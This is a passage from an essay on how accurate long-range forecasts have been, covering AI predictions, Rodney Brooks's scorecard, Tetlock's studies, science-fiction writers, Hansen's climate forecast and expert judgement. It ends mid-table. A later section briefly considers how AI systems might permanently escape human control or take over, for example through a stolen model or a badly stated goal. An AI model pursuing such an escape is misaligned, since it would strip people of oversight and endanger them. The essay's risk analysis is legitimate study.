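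The finding that forecasters favour a particular horizon still held after the correction, but it is much weaker for ordinary AI researchers than for futurists. Armstrong and Sotala also argued, without relying on the faulty column, that people predict progress fairly well when it comes from steady work but not when it needs a new idea. Many forecasters had argued that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain's processing power, without showing that no new ideas were needed.

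### Confident claims that machines would fail

Sceptics have a long record of wrong predictions too. In 1950 Turing listed things people said a machine would never do, including learning from experience, using words properly and making someone fall in love with it. He thought people were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and did one job each. Most such claims had no date, so nobody could say when they had failed. Some sceptical arguments can't be disproved by anything a machine does. The philosopher John Searle, for example, argued in 1980 that a program could hold a perfect conversation without understanding a word.

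Other sceptics did commit themselves to something that people could check.

| Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Levy, chess master, 1968: no program will beat him in a match within ten years | 1978 | Right; he lost to one in 1989 | None |
| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist, 1979: no program that only plays chess will be able to beat anyone | None | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 | Wrong, but undated |
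| Piet Hut, astrophysicist, 1997: a computer may need a hundred years or more to beat humans at Go | 2097 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | About 80 years too late |
| Rémi Coulom, Go programmer, 2014: maybe ten years until a program beats a top player | 2024 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 8 years too late |

Hut's error is larger than any in the first table, and he made it only weeks after Deep Blue's victory, although he did say "may". Coulom is a more worrying case because he had written one of the best Go programs in the world and was predicting progress in his own speciality. He also said he didn't like making predictions.

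In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of a task that would be hard for computers. They wrote that it was difficult to imagine anyone finding the rules for a left turn across oncoming traffic. Six years later Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles, with people on board in case of trouble. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down all the rules, but they hadn't expected engineers to have computers learn from data instead.

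More recently, the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT one of his exams, marked it a D and bet in January 2023 that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by 2029. That March, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam. Caplan wrote that AI enthusiasts had raised false alarms for decades, but that GPT-4 was a real advance.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, is harder to score, because a sceptic can be right about deadlines and methods but wrong about what machines will eventually do. Armstrong said in a talk that Dreyfus was basically claiming in 1965 that AI had nearly reached the limit of its potential. If so, he was badly wrong. But Dreyfus was attacking the methods that Simon and Newell used and the dates they gave, and for decades he was closer to the truth than they were on both. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh,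 2014) uses his criticism as one of its five case studies.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, has kept the most public record of any sceptic. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robots, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most have the form "no earlier than" a given year, and a few have the form "by" a given year. He also listed some things he did not expect to happen in his lifetime, meaning before 2050.

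In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that he had done "pretty well" but had been a little too optimistic, though people had considered him very pessimistic in 2018. By the summer of 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he had judged every prediction due before 2030, settling seven of them early. For example, he had predicted that driverless taxis wouldn't operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading company, was in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. He had also predicted that electric cars wouldn't make up 30% of US sales before 2027, and in 2025 they were below 8.5%.

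This is a good record, but the form of Brooks's predictions makes it easier to achieve. If he says that a robot won't carry parcels to the door before 2028 and it happens in 2060, he counts as right. A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the date given, so an extreme pessimist could get a perfect score. When Brooks also gave a latest date, he could be wrong about that too. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week by 2026, but both companies in the business have paused them.

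Brooks also judges his own predictions. One still open is that no driverless taxi service will let people choose their pick-up and drop-off points in any part of a major US city before 2032. A Waymo passenger in San Francisco might think such a service already exists. Brooks replies that they don't really drive themselves, because people in control centres give instructions when the cars can't handle a situation. The distinction is reasonable, but he drew it after the event and it favours him. He did waive it for the prediction about 50 cities.

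His best-known hit has a similar problem. Brooks predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning, the method of training large networks of artificial neurons, would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as fulfilling this. He admits that he didn't foresee language models and was lucky with the date. But language models are a form of deep learning, so on a strict reading the prediction hasn't come true yet.

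Brooks thinks many people wrongly assume that research, publicity and large-scale use move at the same speed. Avoiding this mistake may have helped him make good predictions about taxis and electric cars, which depend on factories, regulators and customers. When he was wrong, he was usually too optimistic. For example, he expected talking assistants with a long-term memory to be in use by 2025. On 1 January 2026 he wrote that this might have happened if language models had not come along, though the assistants would have been less fluent.

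### Predictions that are still open

Kurzweil's most famous prediction is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. By Jones and Bergen's standard, one already has, in five-minute conversations. That result doesn't settle the $10,000 bet Kurzweil made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, which requires three judges to each spend two hours interviewing the machine and two hours with each of three people. Kurzweil also predicts that the "singularity", when machine intelligence will vastly exceed all human intelligence, will come in 2045. He put the difference at a factor of a billion, but nobody knows how to measure it.

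Vernor Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He was right that it wouldn't arrive before 2005, and 2030 is four years away. Hans Moravec predicted that robots with human intelligence would be common by about 2038.

Each available measurement covers only part of what these men predicted. Mertens and colleagues measured whether AI models do text-based tasks acceptably, which is far short of superhuman intelligence. Their latest figures are a year old and describe old models. Epoch AI's capability index shows that newer models are much better than older ones, but not how many more points a model would need to surpass people at everything. METR's test of whether AI models could speed up the training of a language model covered one narrow task on a limited budget.

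Moravec's prediction also requires physical skills, which are harder for machines than text. In January Brooks wrote that no laboratory had demonstrated a robot that could find its way around a cluttered home with even a single step in it, as small children do. His judgement deserves some weight because one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, though he also runs a firm whose robots compete with the humanoid robots he criticises. A machine could surpass people in thought and still be unable to help an old man out of the bath, so if Brooks is right, Vinge's prediction could come true even if Moravec's fails.

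### What a missed date proves

Early optimists set dates that were badly wrong. This is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it isn't evidence that the predicted events will never happen. A computer beat the world chess champion thirty years after Simon and Newell's deadline. The chess expert who laughed at their prediction would have been wrong if he meant that a computer would never win.

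Counting failures also makes the optimists look worse than they were. Armstrong and Sotala found 15 predictions of human-level AI that had already failed by 2012. But until such a machine exists, every prediction whose date has passed will have failed, even one made the year before the machine arrives. People would therefore see a string of misses whether the machine was five years away or five hundred.

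People also remember wrong predictions more than right ones. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as made the well-known public forecasts before 1980. Most respondents correctly predicted that human-level AI wouldn't arrive by 2014. Hardly anyone quotes them, and Armstrong and Sotala's collection seems to include the whole survey as a single prediction. People can also remember predictions as bolder than they were. In his talk, Armstrong described the scientists at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name, as more or less predicting human-level AI after a few months' work. In their proposal, they had promised "a significant advance" on one or more problems in a summer, which was optimistic but much less foolish.

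The record therefore supports a wider range of dates in both directions, rather than a rule that AI always takes longer than people expect. In 2014, Coulom said it would take "maybe ten years" for a Go program to beat a top player, and it took two. Someone who had learned from Simon and Newell to multiply every forecast by four would have expected it in 2054.

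## How accurate are long-range forecasts in general?

People have been poor at predicting when AI will advance. Either AI is unusually hard to forecast or hardly anyone can forecast any subject decades ahead. In 2019 Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate long-range forecasts have been, since grantmakers like his employer rely on them. He looked for studies in which researchers had checked large collections of forecasts, and he commissioned another. He could learn very little from any of them.

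### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Many old forecasts are too vague to judge, such as one from 1964 that there would be "high-IQ machines" by 2000. Another 1964 forecast was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use by 1988 at the latest, but nobody specified how often a reliable forecast has to be right. Forecasts with numbers are easier to judge, though judges can still disagree about them. In 1972 someone forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. A judge who wants the exact number would mark this wrong, one who allows a 5% error would mark it right, and one who compares the predicted rise with the actual rise would find it about a quarter too big.

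Judges may also lack the records they need, as with the 1967 forecast of the American population. The researchers Muehlhauser commissioned had to guess when judging a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, because they found figures only for other years.

A forecaster may deserve little credit even for a forecast that clearly came true, because anyone can be right by predicting something obvious, such as that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. To tell whether forecasters were skilled or the questions were easy, a researcher needs a baseline, which is the score a simple method would have got on the same questions. One such method is to extend the existing trend. Another is to poll educated people, but the poll has to be taken when the forecasts are made, so it is too late to run one for forecasts from 1964.

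Forecasters had little reason to be careful. Muehlhauser found that most gave no probabilities and that many forecasting exercises had no clear plan for checking the results. As far as he could tell, even the people who ran or paid for the best-known long-range studies never went back to see who was right.

These problems hide good forecasting as well as bad, so Muehlhauser didn't conclude that long-range forecasting is impossible.

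### Success rates from 14% to 76%

Studies of forecast accuracy have reported very different success rates. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) summarises several of these studies and adds its own. Of the studies it summarises, Fye and colleagues (2013) found the lowest success rates. They checked forecasts that a technological event would happen in a given year. About 38–39% succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% at eleven years or more.

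Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted year. For a forecast made in 2000 about 2020, that means any time from 2014 to 2026. Distant forecasts did much worse even though this rule gave them more room for error. Fye and colleagues left out horizons of more than 20 years as outliers, so the 14% doesn't cover anything nearly as distant as Lovelock's 84 years.

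In 2002, Richard Albright published a more mixed result for 100 forecasts from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. According to Muehlhauser (2016), *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, eight judges rated each forecast from 1 (remarkable and true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), with 3 meaning "not yet". Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% were. This rule was strict, since a forecast rated 2 by seven judges and 3 by the eighth would average 2.125 and fail.

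About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. They correctly predicted that businesses everywhere would use computers and that satellites would broadcast directly to homes. They were wrong about months-long human hibernation and about mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser thinks they meant that 90–95% of the forecasts would come true, because they gave odds as high as five to one, or 83%, for a separate list of "less likely" innovations. If they gave each of the 100 forecasts a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45. Giving every forecast a 50% chance would have produced a better (lower) score of 0.25. They did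 write that the book was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, but it is hard to read a list of a hundred "very likely" innovations as anything but predictions.

The most encouraging result is Kott and Perconti's own. The two US Army Research Laboratory researchers collected 81 forecasts about the technology of land warfare in about 2020 from five sources, including a novel, published between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts from 0 to 1, giving partial credit to those that were partly right, and the average grade was 0.76. A smaller study by Parente and Anderson-Parente had a similar result. In 1981, forecasters had predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen and that nine others wouldn't. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time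 in twenty.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues, 2013 | Technological events | The event happened close to the forecast year | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Albright, 2002 | 100 innovations, from 1967 for 2000 | Eight judges gave an average rating of 2 or lower | About 45% overall, 80% in computing and communications |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente, 2011 | 18 developments in mental health care, from 1981 for 2011 | The development happened or didn't, as predicted | 72% |
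| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, from the 1990s for about 2020 | Someone had tested a full system, offered it for sale or put it to trial use | 76% (average grade) |

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from differences in grading. Suppose someone forecast in 2000 that armies would have robot scout vehicles by 2020, and a working one appeared in 2008. Kott and Perconti would mark the forecast right because the vehicle existed by 2020, while Fye and colleagues would mark it wrong because it appeared too early. Kott and Perconti also gave credit for a well-tested system in any country, even if no army ever bought it.

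The choice of forecasts matters just as much. According to Kott and Perconti, a major weapons programme takes around 20 years to go from concept to first use, so much of what armies would have in 2020 was probably already being researched or designed in the 1990s. In 1967, by contrast, nobody was close to making people hibernate. Kott and Perconti's list also includes contradictory forecasts. One forecaster expected an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship and another expected none on any ground or air vehicle, so one of them was almost bound to be right. But Kott and Perconti also made the test harder by turning statements that something was possible into predictions that it would happen.

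The graders may have been generous, since their own employer develops the kind of technology they were judging. Kott and Perconti worry more about the inventions that nobody predicted. Their score leaves these out, so an army planner who correctly predicted ten new weapons but missed the one that decided the war would have scored 100%.

Despite these differences, Kott and Perconti found the same pattern as Albright. Forecasts about gathering, processing or disrupting information averaged 0.87, and forecasts about vehicles, weapons and armour averaged 0.65.

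### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Success rates like these don't show whether knowing a subject helps people forecast it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied this question since the 1980s, and his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* is the work people most often cite against experts. It has a reputation for proving that experts forecast no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, and that nobody can predict events more than about five years ahead.

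Tetlock and colleagues point out that the book proved neither. Experts did beat chance, but they had trouble beating well-informed people from other fields or a simple rule that things will keep happening as often as they have before. Their accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, but the book couldn't show how accurate forecasts are beyond ten or 25 years. Muehlhauser learned from Tetlock that its "long-term" forecasts mostly looked three to five years ahead, because few of the longer ones had reached their end dates.

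Tetlock had asked some people for forecasts 25 years ahead, and by 2022 he and his colleagues could score them. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within five, ten and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list of 21 and also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions. Four people in the first group and 11 in the second specialised in nuclear weapons, and nine in the second specialised in border disputes. The table gives the Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts.

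| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Giving every case the average rate of change | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Always predicting no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

All these scores are well below 0.25 because change was rare. Someone with no knowledge of the subject could have scored 0.12 by giving every country a zero chance of going nuclear, so the differences between the rows matter more than the scores themselves. The third row is a tough baseline because it uses the true rate of change over the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

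The nuclear specialists did clearly better than the other forecasters. On average they gave a 72% chance to the countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while the others gave 52% and 13%. When the specialists put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that specialists would exaggerate the danger, since a frightening subject is good for their careers. The specialists had no advantage on questions about borders.

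Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's faults. The samples were small, the test of expertise was crude, and people spent only about a minute on each country. The scale had steps of 10%, so anyone who thought a country had a 3% chance had to answer zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. They had also picked slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the result as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

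The successes also depend on very few events. Only three countries on the lists became declared nuclear powers, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. People who answered in 1997 got credit on the 25-year question for Pakistan, which tested its weapons a year later. Only North Korea went nuclear more than ten years after a forecast, and the 1988 group was right to worry about it. But forecasters also had to be right about the countries that stayed non-nuclear for the full 25 years, including Brazil, Egypt and Taiwan, which a careless forecaster might well have expected to go nuclear.

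History could also have gone differently. The specialists gave Iran a 52% chance of openly acquiring nuclear weapons within 25 years, but it didn't. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran, Iraq, Libya and Saudi Arabia had all done so. Everyone's scores became much worse, but the specialists still led, though by less.

Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the scores to project accuracy at longer horizons. They estimated that after a little over 50 years, border forecasts would be no better than assigning 50% to everything, while nuclear forecasts would still be better after 100 years. They based these curves on horizons of only five, ten and 25 years. Beating 50% is also a low standard for rare events, since always predicting no change would usually beat it too.

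### Science-fiction writers and futurists

Most people who write about the distant future do so in essays, without giving probabilities. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how often such people are right. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that nobody can predict that far ahead. He paid a research firm, Arb, to check predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for their stories rather than their accuracy.

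Arb searched about a third of the three men's nonfiction for predictions and graded each one for accuracy and difficulty. Predictions counted as difficult if they went beyond existing trends or were unusually detailed. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead.

| | Right | Wrong | Unclear | Share right, ignoring unclear | Difficult predictions right |
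|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 1 of 17 |

Asimov made the most impressive correct predictions. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on their phone screens. But he also expected ordinary ground traffic to float a foot or two above the road. Clarke expected robots all over Mars by 1983. One of Heinlein's correct predictions was that there would be no time travel.

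Karnofsky judged Asimov quite impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein bad, and concluded that their overall record was fine for people who were mostly guessing. Leech (2022) similarly wrote in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, the report on Arb's work, that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

These figures are uncertain. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. If unclear predictions counted as wrong, the success rates would fall to 35%, 40% and 28%. The difficulty ratings are also subjective. Karnofsky was impressed by Clarke's prediction that people would be able to do business from Bali as easily as from London. Arb first rated it difficult but later changed the rating.

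All three writers predicted what technology could do more accurately than they predicted its effects on the economy or culture. Asimov was right on 11 of 15 predictions about what technology could do (73%), but on only 12 of 37 about its effects (32%). Clarke was right on 51% and 40%, respectively, and Heinlein on 41% and 19%.

The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict when he graded people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. All of them had poor records. The physicist Michio Kaku was right 3% of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu couldn't give several others a percentage because their predictions were too vague or too far in the future.

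Luu's and Karnofsky's results differ partly because they graded different people. Luu graded professional futurists, who sell bold visions, while Karnofsky's subjects included Asimov, who wrote essays on the side. Luu also seems to be a stricter grader. He judged 7% of Kurzweil's predictions correct, far below the lowest share that any of Stuart Armstrong's volunteers gave, though they graded a different list.

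Karnofsky and Luu also used different standards. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can make surprising predictions that come true reasonably often, and he ignores how confident they were. Luu asks which methods work, so he compares futurists with people who knew an industry from the inside, such as the early leaders of Microsoft. He admits that he picked these people from memory because they had done well, which makes the comparison unfair. His list of good predictors also includes Bryan Caplan, who was right every time, mostly by betting against other people's rash claims. That record doesn't include Caplan's later bet that AI wouldn't get A's on his exams.

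Luu's explanation of the failures is more useful than his percentages. The poor predictors applied one big idea to everything, knew their subjects only superficially, and never seriously examined their past mistakes. He found the same habits in people who now write about the very distant future, especially a reliance on the idea that exponential growth will feed on itself and accelerate. This idea is close to I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Luu hasn't refuted that argument, since careless thinkers can still be right, but he gives a good reason to ignore anyone who extrapolates a curve and can't explain what drives it.

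Karnofsky replies, in effect, that today's AI forecasters work much harder than the science-fiction writers did, surveying researchers, weighing objections and stating probabilities. He adds that even if their forecasts are only as good as Asimov's, people should take them seriously. That seems right, but a claim with a 40% chance of being true is still more likely to be false, and a reader can't tell in advance whether its author will do as well as Asimov or as badly as Heinlein.

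### What makes a distant forecast possible

Some things are easy to forecast because they change slowly. A 1980 forecast of the world's population in 2000 was 6.35 billion, and the true figure was about 3% lower. More than half of the people alive in 2000 had already been born when the forecast appeared.

Steady trends also help forecasters. Albright suggested that Kahn and Wiener did well on computers because people could already see in 1967 that machines were getting better and cheaper every year. Trends are less reliable when a forecaster expects them to speed up. According to Luu, Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. If that continued, people could expect to have more years left as they got older. But Kurzweil had rounded up the current rate, which was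 about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and the worldwide figure was high largely because poor countries were catching up.

Forecasters can do better still if they understand what causes the change. The political scientist Daniel Treisman used this to explain why expertise helped with forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues agree with him in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*. To build a bomb, a country needs certain materials, skills and motives, and specialists know what to look for. Borders change for various local reasons, and someone who understands Quebec may know nothing about Eritrea. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, nuclear specialists scored 0.98 at picking out the countries that would change within five years and 0.97 at 25 years. On borders, forecasters' scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75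 over the same span.

Treisman adds that expertise is most useful when causes are fairly regular, because everyone can make the forecast when they are very regular and no one can when they are too irregular. He also thinks the distant future is sometimes easier to predict than the near future. His example is the effect of economic development on democracy, which is easier to forecast over the long run than over a few years.

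#### Hansen's forecast of global warming

A climate forecast from 1981 had all these advantages. James Hansen and six colleagues at NASA projected in the journal Science that the world would warm by about 0.4°C by 2010. It warmed by about 0.5°C. The forecast was bold because the Earth had cooled slightly between about 1940 and the mid-1960s and had only recently started to warm again.

Hansen and his colleagues didn't get their answer by extending the temperature record, which would have been little help. They worked roughly as follows:

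1. They estimated how much carbon dioxide people would add to the air under faster and slower growth in energy use.
2. They used the known physics of how the gas absorbs heat to work out how much extra energy the Earth would retain.
3. They used a simple climate model to work out how much the surface would eventually warm, including the effect of extra water vapour in warmer air.
4. They allowed for the oceans, which absorb heat and delay the warming.

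Lovelock forgot the oceans when he drew a straight line from carbon dioxide to temperature. Hansen's team still had to guess what people would do, but energy use changes slowly because power stations last for decades. Every plausible estimate of carbon dioxide's effect meant warming, so the team could get its strength somewhat wrong and still get the direction right.

Other climate forecasts have also been accurate, so Hansen's is more than the kind of convenient anecdote that Muehlhauser complains people usually pick when they argue about forecasting. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections from climate models published between 1970 and 2007, and ten matched the warming that followed. The number rose to 14 after correcting for wrong guesses about emissions and other outside influences, because the scientists had understood the climate better than they had predicted people's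 behaviour.

### How much of this support does a takeover forecast have?

The forecast that machines will surpass people in ability has the best support. It is about information technology, where past forecasters did best, and researchers can measure the trend, as Mertens and colleagues did with text-based tasks. But their measurements cover less than two years, and AI is changing much faster than anything Tetlock chose to study. Kahn and Wiener's successful computing forecasts were mostly that existing machines and networks would become cheaper and more common. Predictions of thinking machines from the same period, which also depended on new ideas, failed.

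Forecasts that machines will displace people from work have less support, because they depend on what employers, unions, customers and governments do with the technology. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were all weaker on that kind of question. But some of the relevant factors change slowly. A hospital can't replace its staff and buildings in a year, so a forecast about its nurses five years from now may be safer than one about the software they will use.

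Predicting whether machines will permanently escape human control looks more like predicting a border change than predicting a nuclear programme. An escape could happen in many ways, such as through a careless company, a stolen model or a badly stated goal, and people would be trying to stop it. No system has yet escaped for good, so there are no past cases from which to learn the warning signs. Specialists might still know more than everyone else, but so did Tetlock's border specialists, and their forecasts were no more accurate than those of non-specialists.

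Forecasters have no slow variable to follow and no tested model for predicting whether machines will replace humans as the dominant form of life. The closest equivalent to Hansen's calculation is the equation that Chan and colleagues use for self-improving AI, which also sets out causes that other people can check. But while Hansen was unsure how much the world would warm, the returns to AI research are so uncertain that we don't know whether progress would speed up or slow down. The equation also covers only how quickly software improves.

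Waiting for the results wouldn't necessarily settle who has been forecasting well. In 1997 Tetlock also asked his forecasters about nuclear war. The nuclear specialists put the chance of one within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. There was no war, so the specialists got better scores. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if there had been one, the specialists would have scored worse than the others, at 0.85 against 0.73. Nobody knows whether the true risk was tiny or the world was lucky. The same problem affects forecasts of AI catastrophe, such as those from a 2022 tournament on existential risk, because someone who puts the chance of a takeover at zero every year will have a perfect score until one happens.

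## Whose judgement about the distant future deserves weight?

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 today, so most readers judge it by who made it. Newspapers covered Lovelock's prediction about robots because he was a famous scientist. People who call someone an expert on the future may mean that he is well known, that he did great work in another science, that he knows a lot about AI, or that his earlier forecasts came true, and hardly anyone fits all four descriptions.

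| | Famous | Achievement outside AI | Knowledge of AI | Forecasting record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Lovelock | Yes | Yes | Little | Mixed, with some very large errors |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Yes | Little | Yes | Nobody has scored one |
| A typical AI researcher | No | Varies | Yes | Nobody has scored one |
| A typical superforecaster | No | Varies | Varies | Good, mostly on questions due within a year |

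Fame is a poor guide to whose judgement deserves weight. In his 2005 book, Philip Tetlock found that experts whom journalists often consulted were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. Editors probably prefer a guest who says that machines will rule by 2100 to one who qualifies the prediction.

Achievement in another science shows that someone can recognise good evidence in a subject he knows. People listened to Lovelock's views on machines because of his scientific achievements, but his work on detecting traces of gas had taught him nothing about how engineers train a neural network.

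Expertise in AI helps more with predicting what the next few models will be able to do than with predicting what people will do with them. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outdo them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, software reads many scans well, but hospitals still train radiologists, who also have to talk to other doctors and decide what to do about odd results. Hinton was using what machines could do to predict who would have a job, and he had no special knowledge of employment.

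Superforecasters do well partly because they look up base rates and change their minds in small steps. These habits help them predict elections a few months away, but nobody has shown that they help with predictions about 2100.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein disagreed for years about expert judgement. Kahneman had documented how often confident professionals are wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders who order their crews out of a building just before the floor gives way and can't say how they knew. In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009), they tried to work out when each was right, and they largely agreed.

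Kahneman and Klein concluded that an expert's hunch deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that certain signs reliably go with certain outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A nurse on a ward for premature babies meets both. Infected babies tend to look and behave differently before the blood test comes back, and she soon finds out whether she was right. Kahneman and Klein thought that people who pick individual shares or make long-term political forecasts don't meet these conditions.

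Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to get typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease himself and made his predictions come true.

Neither condition holds for predictions of a machine takeover decades away. There are no past cases to learn from, and feedback will come too late to teach the forecaster anything, or may never come if the prediction is right.

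AI researchers have good intuitions about some things. An engineer who has trained hundreds of models may sense that a training run is about to fail, because she has usually learned within days whether such hunches were right. But Kahneman and Klein warned that professionals often have skill at some parts of their work and none at others, without noticing where it stops. The engineer may feel just as sure that civilisation is heading for disaster, though she has had no such feedback on predictions of that kind.

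An expert's earnestness is good evidence that they believe their prediction, but little evidence that it is accurate. For example, in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to make AI systems follow human values, wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" According to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), he put the chance above 10% within the next decade.

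Hinton was more careful that month. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he told the BBC a 10% chance within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". In 2024 he gave 10–20% over thirty years, so his estimate of the yearly risk seems to have risen.

These conditions apply only to hunches. A forecaster can also reason from a model that other people have tested, as James Hansen did with global warming, and then it hardly matters whether he has good intuitions. When an expert has had no chance to develop a reliable intuition, readers should ask to see the reasoning behind the forecast.

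### Experts outside their own field

When Lovelock turned from gases to machines, he did what the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassing. Ballantyne's 2019 paper "Epistemic Trespassing" describes thinkers who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they aren't. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a remedy for many kinds of illness.

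Experts who make claims outside their own field are often confident because they have been right many times in it and don't know enough about the new field to see what they are missing. Lovelock's argument from the speed of electrical signals is an example.

But Ballantyne also points out that many important questions span several fields. To judge whether machines will escape human control and kill everyone, you would have to know what AI systems will be able to do, how well companies guard their computers, whether an engineered virus could reach every island, and how fast governments would react. Nobody is an expert in all of this, so an AI researcher who estimates the chance of extinction is trespassing too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* concedes that AI researchers may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors.

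Trespassing doesn't always push people towards optimism. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the highest answers, 60–80%, came from three professors of mathematics at Chalmers University in Gothenburg. Others thought the risk was low, and some said that nobody knew enough to estimate it. The professors' job title doesn't settle whether they were trespassing, because a mathematician can study AI risk seriously. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers, has written books about it. The answer depends on whether they had done the work in the new field, which readers can rarely tell from a newspaper's description of them.

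#### Clarke's first law

Arthur C. Clarke's first law is that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he says it is impossible, he is very probably wrong. Ernest Rutherford, for example, was 62 when he dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933. A team in Chicago had a nuclear reactor running nine years later.

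Clarke supported his law with cases like this one. He chose them because the scientists were wrong, so the cases can't show how often scientists are wrong when they call something impossible. Elderly physicists have long been right to dismiss perpetual-motion machines, but nobody collects those cases. Nobody seems to have tested the law on a fair sample.

The other half of the law is safer but tells us very little, because a claim that something is possible has no deadline and so can never be proved wrong. Applied to Lovelock, the law implies that he was probably wrong in 2015 to think computers could never have intuition, and probably right in 2016 that robots *could* take over. But he said that they would, and before 2100, and the law supports neither of those claims.

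### The 2022 tournament

Tetlock and others directly compared subject experts with skilled forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or threats to humanity in general.

Superforecasters and AI specialists forecast the chances of two levels of disaster. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. In the organisers' first report, published in 2023, the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at about 2%, and the median AI specialist put it at 12%. The medians for extinction were lower, but the ratio between them was larger.

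| Group | Median chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
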